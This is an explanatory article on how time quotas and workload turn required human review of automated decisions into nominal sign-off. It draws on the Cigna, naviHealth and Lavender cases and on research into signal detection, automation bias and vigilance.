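# Nominal human sign-off on consequential automated decisions under time quotas

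## What human sign-off is and why rules require it

Human sign-off means that an authorised person must approve a proposed decision before it takes effect. Insurers, employers, welfare offices and armies all use it, and it has become a common safeguard where decisions are largely automated. Three reported cases raise doubts about how much protection it provides. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 through a matching process called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Journalists, and patients' families in a lawsuit, have alleged that staff at naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, had to keep patients' stays in care close to the length predicted by a tool called nH Predict. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported in *Why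 human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds approving each strike on people in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants.

All three organisations dispute these accounts. In each account, a person had to approve the decision and formally did. How can a required review continue in name when reviewers have no time to do it?

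### The review step

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes an ordinary version of human sign-off. Software reads a case, sorts it into a category and proposes an action. A member of staff then sees a summary and can approve the proposal, edit it or refer the case to someone else. The choice is logged, and the decision is sent to the person it affects, who may lose a benefit, get a bill or be turned down for a job.

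Whoever designed the software settles much of the decision before the reviewer opens the case, by choosing what goes into the summary and which action appears as the default. The reviewer may never see a fact that the summary leaves out. Disagreeing can also take more work than approving. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. A reviewer with that full right may still be able to approve with one click, but have to open the file, write a reason and perhaps defend it to a manager in order to disagree. When dozens of cases are waiting, approving is the quickest way to get through them.

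Human sign-off also has to happen while the outcome can still change. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator requires this for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks do not count. The draft also emphasises records of how and when a human took part.

Records are useful, but a log entry with a name, a time and the word "approved" looks the same whether the reviewer read the file for twenty minutes or never opened it. An auditor who checks only that every decision has an approval will find nothing wrong, and can't check further unless the log also records what the reviewer looked at and for how long. This is a large part of how a review can continue in name only.

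### Three purposes

Rules that call for a human decision-maker are now very common. *The right to human decision*, a legal and ethical analysis, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important automated decisions. Together, the endorsing bodies have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven go further and call for "meaningful" human input.

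These policies have three distinct purposes: catching errors, exercising judgment that the rules reserve for a person, and establishing who is responsible.

One reason to require human sign-off is that a reviewer can catch errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives the example of a program that flags a payment as possible fraud because the amount is enormous, when a human would see immediately that somebody had put a comma in the wrong place. Green reads the research on how well reviewers do this as mostly discouraging. He finds that people accept bad recommendations, and that when they do overrule a program, they often do so wrongly. He cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's mistakes. Reviewers can therefore catch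 errors, but the presence of a reviewer is poor evidence that errors have been caught.

Reserving certain judgments for people is a different kind of reason for sign-off, because it would still apply if the machine were more accurate than the person. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's automated system has a high impact on people's lives. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin have allowed judges to consult computerised risk scores at sentencing, provided the judge keeps discretion over how much weight to give them. A sentence is supposed to fit the individual defendant's circumstances, and a score built on general patterns will leave some of those out.

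Sign-off also settles who must answer for the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that people often invoke human oversight as a guarantee of accountability as well as safety, but warns that it can make the human a scapegoat for failures outside their control. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Regulators also found that Boeing had misled them about the system, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information on it.

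A signature on a refusal letter can assign responsibility for the decision even if the signer never opened the file. But catching errors and exercising judgment require someone to read the case and think about it, which reviewers stop doing when time runs short.

A signature of this kind may not make anyone responsible in more than a formal sense. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation, and were in control of their own actions. A reviewer with one second to decide and no file does not know enough. On this view, the organisation can name a reviewer, but that reviewer is not morally responsible for the outcome. However, a doctor who signs thousands of refusals unread knows that she has not read them, and could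 decline to sign. That seems to make her answerable for the practice of signing unread, but it leaves open who is answerable for the mistake in any particular case, and whether that includes the managers who set the pace.

### Four conditions for meaningful review

Meaningful review is done by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different decision. In nominal review, an organisation records a review that could not have changed the outcome because the reviewer lacked time, information or authority. Other writers make much the same distinction. *LAAF* contrasts "ceremonial" with "substantive" review, and the EU guidelines that Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* use the term "token gesture". In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe organisations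 that keep nominal oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations.

*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an everyday example of human review without enough time. A hiring manager sees each applicant's answers on a screen, along with a red, amber or green rating. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as fully automated even though a person clicked the button. It saw this pattern where there were many applications. Green applicants in the same round may get a proper reading, so the same process can involve meaningful review for some people and nominal review for others. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*,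 the finding comes from a review of more than 30 employers, most of which had thought their tools only supported human decisions.

The condition can be put as simple arithmetic. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, substantive review is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C$$

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Suppose two clerks have 14 working hours a day between them and a file takes ten minutes to check properly. They can check 84 files. If 400 arrive every day and all must go out, each file gets about two minutes, and the review stops being the one that the organisation said it needed.

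A reviewer needs enough information to spot the algorithm's mistakes. In an example from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a warehouse algorithm flags a worker as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues, and the reviewer quickly notices that he had a dentist appointment that day. She can do this only if she can see his calendar. If her screen shows only clock-in times, she has the same data as the algorithm and no reason to disagree with it, no matter how long she spends on the case.

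**Competence.** The same document imagines software that rates job applicants' leadership from their writing style. An experienced interviewer concludes that a candidate is not a leader, but the program gives him a 9. If she doesn't know how the program produces its scores or how often it is wrong, she can't tell whether to trust the score or her own judgment, and the score looks more precise. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports a similar problem in the Basque Country. Police and judges there use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence between partners, but many reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them without question.

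**Authority.** A manager gets an automatic email flagging one of her staff as underperforming. She sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has ever told her how to change anything in the system. The error remains even though she has enough time and knowledge to recognize it.

Reviewers can also have formal authority that they rarely use. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the power to correct the result, but according to their handbook, the system recorded every change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that they rarely went against the program because they feared punishment if they were wrong. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned corrections, and that advisers had too much work and too little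 training. The conditions tend to fail together like this, so it is hard to repair a review by fixing just one of them.

Someone can meet all four conditions and still approve every decision without checking it. Sterz and colleagues therefore also require "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), another framework for human oversight, lists willingness alongside authority and expertise. The EDPS's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against what welfare recipients had declared and sent debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. Intention may not have been the only problem, because a volume target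 also leaves less time for each case, and an observer would struggle to tell whether a reviewer was unwilling or hurried.

### When a quick look is enough

A fast review can still be meaningful, because some cases depend on one visible fact. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Sterz and colleagues go further and count a reflex as a real decision. In their view, a supervisor who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button has exercised effective oversight in a fraction of a second. The Dutch Data Protection Authority declines to name an ideal review time because it depends on the context.

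Approving a machine's proposal is usually harder than rejecting it, which matters for mass approvals. One glance can be enough to reject a proposal, because a single misplaced comma or wrong name is reason enough. A reviewer who sees no such error has ruled out only that kind of mistake, and others may be deeper in the file. A quick approval is therefore sound when the visible fact settles the whole question, as with the photograph of the driver, but much weaker when the question is whether a patient needed a test or whether a man is a combatant.

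### Insurance terms

Two of the three cases come from American health insurance, which has its own vocabulary.

An insurer whose plan covers blood tests can still refuse to pay for a particular one if it decides the test was not a **medical necessity**, meaning that the patient's condition did not call for it. That is a medical judgment, and insurance laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review the claim before the insurer rejects it on those grounds. This doctor, called a **medical director**, is employed by the insurer to decide whether care is covered. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, consult the coverage policy and apply their own expertise.

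The effect of a refusal depends on when the review happens. Under **prior authorisation**, the insurer decides before the treatment whether it will pay, so a refusal can delay or prevent care. In **payment review after treatment**, the patient has already had the test or operation, and a refusal leaves somebody with the bill. Cigna uses this distinction to defend its disputed reviews, saying that they take place after the service and deny no one care.

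**Medicare Advantage** is the privately run form of Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer manages and pays for their care. The naviHealth dispute concerns members who have left hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The insurer often decides during treatment how many more days it will pay for, and a patient who is refused more days has to leave, appeal or start paying the daily rate.

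## How workload targets set the time per case

Two numbers fix the average time a reviewer can give each case:

$$t = \frac{H}{N}$$

where *H* is the reviewer hours available in a period and *N* is the number of cases that need sign-off. An organisation that settles both has also settled *t*, even if no manager ever writes down a time limit. The two clerks with 14 hours for 400 files had about two minutes for each. If new software sends them 4,000 files a day and nobody hires more clerks, the average falls to about 13 seconds. The clerks now have a time quota that nobody stated.

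Automation tends to reduce the time per case because running software on one more case costs very little, while an hour of a doctor's time costs as much as before. Sometimes a manager can change the number of cases people review with a single setting. EviCore, a company owned by Cigna, reviews treatment requests for insurers that cover about 100 million people. Former employees told ProPublica that its software estimates each request's chance of approval, automatically approves those with the highest chance and sends the rest to nurses and doctors, though only a doctor can refuse a request. Some insiders called the software "the dial" because the company could move the threshold for automatic approval.

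Suppose 1,000 requests a week score below 75% and 3,000 score below 95%. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% triples the reviewers' load, so a team with 400 hours a week has eight minutes per request instead of 24. EviCore may, however, have added reviewers when it raised the threshold. The former employees described the dial as a way to get more refusals. Cigna said on EviCore's behalf that it used algorithms only to speed up approval of appropriate care and reduce administrative work.

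Software can also take cases away from reviewers. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose, partly in the hope that reviewers could concentrate on complex cases. But if software approves all the simple requests, the remaining ones are harder on average, and a time allowance based on the old mix of cases will be too short.

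Other tools shorten the work itself. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, describes a UnitedHealthcare tool that pointed clinicians to the important evidence in a file. In April 2021 an internal committee heard that the tool had cut six to ten minutes from the average review, though a doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. This saving gives reviewers more time to think only if managers don't increase their caseloads. The next month, while discussing a different automated system, committee members worried about the cost of more manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division.

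### Cigna's dashboard

The most detailed public record of a time quota comes from Cigna. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, examined spreadsheets from January and February 2022 that the company shared with more than 70 of its medical directors. Each month's spreadsheet, which one manager called the "productivity dashboard", listed how many cases each doctor had handled, so doctors could compare themselves with their peers. It also gave each type of task a "handle time", which was four minutes for a prior authorisation, two to five for most drug requests, and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision.

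Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated this, so the reporters tried to work it out. They multiplied the number of cases of each type by the handle time for that type, added up the results and divided by the hours the doctor had worked:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i n_i a_i}{H}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases of type *i*, *a* is the time allotted to that type, and *H* is now one doctor's working time for the month. The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. For all but one of the others, it came within one or two percentage points.

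Suppose a doctor works 160 hours, or 9,600 minutes, and decides 1,200 prior authorisations, each allotted four minutes, and 600 drug requests, each allotted three. Her decisions add up to 6,600 allotted minutes, so she scores just under 69%. She gets no extra credit for reading a difficult file more carefully, so to reach 70% she must decide another 30 prior authorisations in the same hours.

Cigna said that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that calculations based on it might be too, but would not say what was wrong. It also said that the metric compared the time a doctor spent on tasks involving medical judgment with time spent on other work, such as meetings and training. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the scores, because some doctors scored above 100%, and nobody can spend more than all of their working time on medical judgment. The reporters' formula does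 explain those scores, because it gives more than 100% to doctors who decide cases in less than the allotted time. Errors in the copy also seem unlikely to have made the formula match the scores so closely.

### What a 70% floor allows

In October 2020, Cigna told one medical director, Dr Debby Day, to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. The formula gives the time per case that this target allowed. Suppose a doctor works on cases for every minute of her day and takes *r* times the allotted time on each. Her working time is then *r* times the allotted minutes she earns, so

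$$S = \frac{1}{r}$$

To score at least 70%, she must keep *r* at or below 1/0.7, or about 1.43. She can therefore average up to 5.7 minutes on a four-minute prior authorisation and 6.4 minutes on a hospital discharge.

Those figures assume that she spends all her hours on cases and none in meetings. If she spends only a fraction *u* of her hours on cases, her score is *u*/*r*. At 85% she can average 4.9 minutes on a prior authorisation, and at 70% exactly four minutes.

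The limit applies to the average, so a doctor can still spend longer on a hard case, but she has to make up the time on other cases. Ten prior authorisations are allotted 40 minutes in total, and a doctor scoring 70% can spend about 57 minutes on them. If one takes 20 minutes, the other nine get about four minutes each.

Cigna said the handle times were the average time its medical directors took to issue a decision, but Day and other former Cigna doctors understood them as the maximum they should spend. An email from Day's boss in 2019 fits her reading better, since he wrote of "the allotment allowed for certain cases". Even an average, though, may have worked much like a maximum for a doctor on a performance plan. The median score was slightly above 70%, so if the handle times were averages for this group, the typical doctor probably spent somewhat over 70% of her hours on cases and the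 rest on other work. A doctor with the same amount of other work could then reach 70% only by keeping close to the average time.

### Debby Day's account

Day joined Cigna in 2005 and reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. She was willing to refuse treatment, and early on she wrote a policy restricting an expensive immune therapy that some doctors were prescribing without good reason. She said Cigna rewarded her because the policy saved millions of dollars.

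By 2019, Day said, the dashboard had become more important in evaluations, and the files reaching her had more mistakes. Cigna had moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Another nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary for a patient with a hip injury. Cigna had also refused a test for a patient said to have a sexually transmitted disease. On appeal, Day worked out that the patient had toenail fungus. She found these errors by reading medical records and checking guidelines, and she cleared fewer cases than many of her peers.

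Day said some colleagues kept pace by pasting in the refusal the nurse had drafted and moving on. She and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close".

In February 2019 Day told her managers that newer doctors were frightened of the counting and kept asking how Cigna measured quality. She and others also asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell them. After Cigna put her on the performance plan, she appealed to human resources. An HR employee replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had "metrics in place that he must hold everyone to". On a recorded call, the supervisor said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but they needed to raise her productivity and did not have much time. Day refused to change how she worked, went on partial leave for several months while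 working part time, and retired in 2022.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee whose views did not represent those of its other clinicians. It said the plan was meant to help her "meet the most basic standards to support patient care", and that its internal ethics process had found no wrongdoing. The company said it expects thorough, independent reviews and does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It said it had never heard of "click and close" and would not tolerate it. It added that patients benefit from quick decisions because prior authorisation requests are often urgent.

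Cigna said that it considered more than one spreadsheet when looking at productivity, and that it used the dashboard mainly to make sure it had enough doctors for the work. It denied using the dashboard to evaluate performance or track how fast individual doctors worked, but later said that managers might use it as "one data point" when a doctor was far out of line with peers. It said transaction volume measured "the amount of work done, not the speed at which it is done", but over a fixed number of hours, the amount of work done determines the average speed. Cigna also said the dashboard had caused "inadvertent confusion" and that it was reassessing its use.

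Cigna denied that doctors' pay or stock depended on refusals or handle times. Day's boss had written in 2019 that transaction volume was one of the factors "we use to determine merit raises, bonus" and stock awards. Both statements could be literally true if Cigna counted volume separately from handle time, but a doctor who wanted a raise would still have had a reason to get through more cases.

### Is it quicker to refuse?

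Day said that doctors met their targets by refusing claims. Cigna replied that this made no sense, because "it would be far quicker to approve all claims". It said refusals take longer because they need a deeper review of the clinical data, a letter, and sometimes a senior reviewer or a call to the treating doctor.

Nurses at Cigna could approve payment themselves, so the doctors mostly saw cases that a nurse doubted or wanted to refuse. The nurse had drafted language to justify a refusal. A doctor who agreed could paste it in, while one who disagreed had to find out what was wrong with the nurse's reasoning. Another former medical director, speaking anonymously, said this made refusing far quicker.

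A doctor who does everything on Cigna's list will probably take longer to refuse than to approve. A doctor who skips the list and accepts the nurse's draft refusal can finish in moments, and a time quota gives her a reason to do so. She could also approve without reading the case, but then she would be overruling the nurse without being able to say why. Cigna could help settle the dispute by publishing how long its doctors spent on approvals and on refusals, and how often appeals reversed the refusals.

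The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that an automated model also produced "faster handle times" and a higher refusal rate in an early test at UnitedHealthcare, as recorded in minutes from 2021. According to the minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence that the original reviews had missed. If that is right, the faster reviews were also better. The result shows only that refusals can rise without slowing the work.

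### The cost of more time

Cigna's doctors refused 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months. The table uses that volume to estimate how many doctors a longer review would need. It starts from the reported 1.2 seconds a claim and assumes that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months and earns $300,000 a year, roughly the median ProPublica found for medical directors at large insurers.

| Average time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed for two months | Their pay |
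|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 | $16,000 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 62 | $3.1 million |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 | $7.8 million |

Reviewing the same claims at four minutes each, the time Cigna allotted to a prior authorisation, would have occupied about 62 doctors who did nothing else. Cigna shared its dashboard with just over 70 doctors, so adding 62 would have almost doubled that group. If doctors could spend only 70% of their hours on cases, the claims would have occupied about 89. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

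The doctor's pay comes to about $10 a claim, for tests that typically cost a few hundred dollars. Former executives said that the whole process for an ordinary refusal, which also includes data entry and screening by a nurse, can cost a few hundred dollars. Four minutes is also probably not enough. Day recalled other medical directors telling her that they could not do a good job on prior authorisations in that time.

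### Other insurers and agencies

Dr Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who joined EviCore in 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. She often reviewed requests from doctors outside her specialty, and she quit after nine months. EviCore said that its clinical staff had high satisfaction and retention, and that missing information was the most common reason for refusal.

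At Aetna, another large insurer, a doctor complained of having to review more than 80 cases a day, according to court records described by Insurance Journal (2018). Bad Faith Insider (2018), which gives the account of the side that sued Aetna, adds that the doctor worked 16-hour days. Those hours allowed about 12 minutes a case, while an eight-hour day would have allowed six. The lawsuit concerned a cancer patient whose treatment Aetna had refused, and a jury awarded $25.6 million. Aetna's lawyer defended the doctors who had refused the treatment. Neither account suggests that software proposed the decisions, so heavy caseloads can shorten reviews even without automation.

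Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner and consists mostly of volumes and deadlines. In October 2025 Blumenthal (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee, asked UnitedHealthcare what it was doing to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing its clinicians. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked the company how many employees and contractors review requests for care after a hospital stay, how many of them are doctors, and how many requests it processes each year. Those figures would allow a rough estimate of the time per case, but a precise estimate would also require the hours reviewers spend on this work.

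Medicare began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in January 2026 through a pilot called WISeR, which covers 13 services in six states. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports complaints from patients and doctors about red tape. *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (ACP, 2025) notes that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has promised that licensed clinicians will make the final decisions. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a 72-hour turnaround for requests made through the contractors' portals. This deadline limits how long patients wait, but it can also become a quota. If requests triple and the number of clinicians stays the same, the contractor must either miss the deadline or cut the time per request by two-thirds.

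An American immigration case from 2025 involved far less time. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security compared about 1.3 million foreign students' records with a national crime database, according to the American Institute of Physics. They found about 16,000 matches, narrowed them to about 6,400, and sent those to the State Department. A match did not necessarily mean that a student had a criminal record. KION, a California broadcaster, reports that for the batch containing one student who sued, a Homeland Security official ordered the terminations 15 minutes after receiving the list back. If that batch held 1,000 names, the official had less than a second for each. "After careful consideration for 15 minutes, terminate everybody, right?" the judge asked, according to Good Morning America. No known target required that speed, and the government later restored the students' status.

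## What a reviewer can detect in seconds

A reviewer has to take in a case before she can judge it, and people can only read so fast. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a 500-word page takes about two minutes. A reviewer gets through about 79 words in 20 seconds, the approval time reported for Lavender's targets, and about five words in the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna.

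Much of this limit comes from the eyes. A reader's eyes stop four or five times a second and take in about seven or eight letters clearly at each stop, so 1.2 seconds allows five or six stops. People can read faster if they give up some understanding. Brysbaert cites an estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning a text to find a particular word. In *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate* (Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues, 2016), participants who saw words flashed one after another managed about 1,200 a minute when they only had to recognise them. The rate fell to 800 when there were more words than short-term memory could hold.

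| Way of reading | Words a minute | Words in 1.2 seconds | Words in 20 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary silent reading | 238 | 5 | 79 |
| Scanning for a particular word | 650 | 13 | 217 |
| Recognising flashed words | 1,200 | 24 | 400 |

Even at the fastest rate, a doctor could not read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But some errors, like the misplaced comma, are visible at a glance. To work out how many errors a hurried reviewer will catch, we need a way to describe detection.

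### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is there when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists developed it to study the senses, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies it to people who monitor AI systems. In human sign-off, the "signal" is an error in the machine's proposal, and each review has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves |
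|---|---|---|
| **Proposal is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Proposal is right** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

An approval is a "correct rejection" when the reviewer rightly rejects the idea that the proposal contains an error. The detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that she objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right proposals that she objects to.

The theory assumes that every case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but there is overlap, because some sound proposals look strange and some bad ones look fine. **Sensitivity**, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At zero, she can't tell right proposals from wrong ones at all. She also has a **threshold**, which is how suspicious she must be before she objects. If suspicion follows a normal curve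 of the same width for both kinds of proposal, then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where *h* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 69% of errors and objects to 5% of sound proposals has a sensitivity of about 2.1.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the detection rate can mislead when used alone. It can fall because a reviewer's sensitivity, her ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, has declined, in which case false alarms go up, or because she has become more reluctant to object, in which case they go down. A reviewer who objects to everything has a perfect detection rate and no sensitivity. Less time should mainly lower a reviewer's sensitivity, while a manager who dislikes objections could make the reviewer more reluctant to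 object.

### The speed-accuracy curve

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the same pattern in insects, rodents and primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* gives the usual explanation, which is that an accurate answer needs more information, and gathering it takes time. *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* explains that people left to themselves mostly answer once they feel confident, so researchers make them respond at many different speeds and measure accuracy at each.

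The resulting curve is flat at first, then rises and levels off. A common formula for it is

$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-(t-\delta)/\tau}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta$$

with *d′* at zero before that. Here *t* is the time per case, *δ* is the delay before any useful information arrives, *τ* sets how slowly sensitivity rises, and *λ* is the highest sensitivity the reviewer can reach on the task.

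All three constants depend on the work. For simple signals on a display, longer viewing improves detection only up to about four seconds, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written for the study of tank crews. Reviewing a long medical file would take far more time. The ceiling also depends on what the reviewer can see. If her screen leaves out the warehouse worker's dentist appointment, *λ* is low and extra time won't help her.

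Suppose the two clerks again have either two minutes or 13 seconds per file, and 1,000 of the files contain machine proposals, 100 of them wrong. Assume a clerk needs five seconds to open a file and find her place (*δ* = 5), *τ* is 60 seconds, and her best possible sensitivity is 2.5. These values are invented, and only the shape of the curve comes from research. If she objects to 5% of the correct proposals at either speed, the formulas give the first two rows below.

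| Time per file | Sensitivity | Errors caught, of 100 | Sound proposals objected to, of 900 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 seconds | 0.3 | 9 | 45 |
| 2 minutes | 2.1 | 69 | 45 |
| 13 seconds, lower threshold | 0.3 | 69 | about 510 |

At 13 seconds she catches 9 errors, compared with about 5 if she objected to the same number of files at random. The last row shows that she can catch 69 errors again by being more suspicious, but only if she objects to more than half of the sound proposals. Somebody then has to deal with nearly 600 objections.

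### Automation bias

The example assumes the clerk judges each file independently. In practice she sees the machine's answer first and may be inclined to accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone followed an incorrect AI estimate to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's estimate led a participant to correct a wrong answer.

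The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the software was right, so the rate among the software's mistakes must have been higher. But someone who estimates a close case twice may cross the line by chance, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often that happens. The software also brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones.

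A 2025 trial in Pakistan gave doctors more time, with 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

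These doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so bad advice can do damage even without a tight time quota. It is harder to say how much of the damage was automation bias, because the trial had no group working without suggestions. Part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Sign-off screens that make approving the easiest option have the same weakness.

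### Attention over long sessions

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His participants watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and were asked to report whenever it moved two steps instead of one. Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

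In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) write that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Detection gets worse when items arrive faster, even if the same proportion contain a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which pictures change every 800 milliseconds and participants must spot the few that stay for 1,120 milliseconds. Their performance falls within three minutes.

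Researchers disagree about whether detection declines because people become less sensitive to signals or because they set a higher threshold for reporting them. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, found a loss of sensitivity with an average effect size of 0.71. Other studies found only a higher threshold, and many had too few false alarms to separate the two explanations.

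It is also unclear how far these findings apply to someone reviewing files. Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when a signal stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction for X-ray screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. An insurance claim also stays on the screen, but a time quota pushes the reviewer to move on quickly, so any error in the claim is in view only briefly.

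### Rare errors

A reviewer may also stop finding errors because there are so few of them. Crosman reported in *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) that bank leaders were starting to worry about staff who overlook the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that participants missed quadrupled when researchers reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80 in their threshold), but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Being a professional made no reliable difference.

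The true effect may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right. Many reviewers never get that feedback, as Debby Day complained at Cigna.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* reports a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, a reviewer who has enough time may still miss a rare error because their attention has drifted.

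In the clerks' example, a clerk can catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rarer. If a better machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 proposals instead of 100, and a clerk with two minutes per file now objects to only 1% of sound proposals, her detection rate falls from 69% to 42%. She misses about 6 errors instead of 31, so fewer people suffer from a wrong decision, but the improvement comes from the machine. Her review now catches about 4 errors instead of 69.

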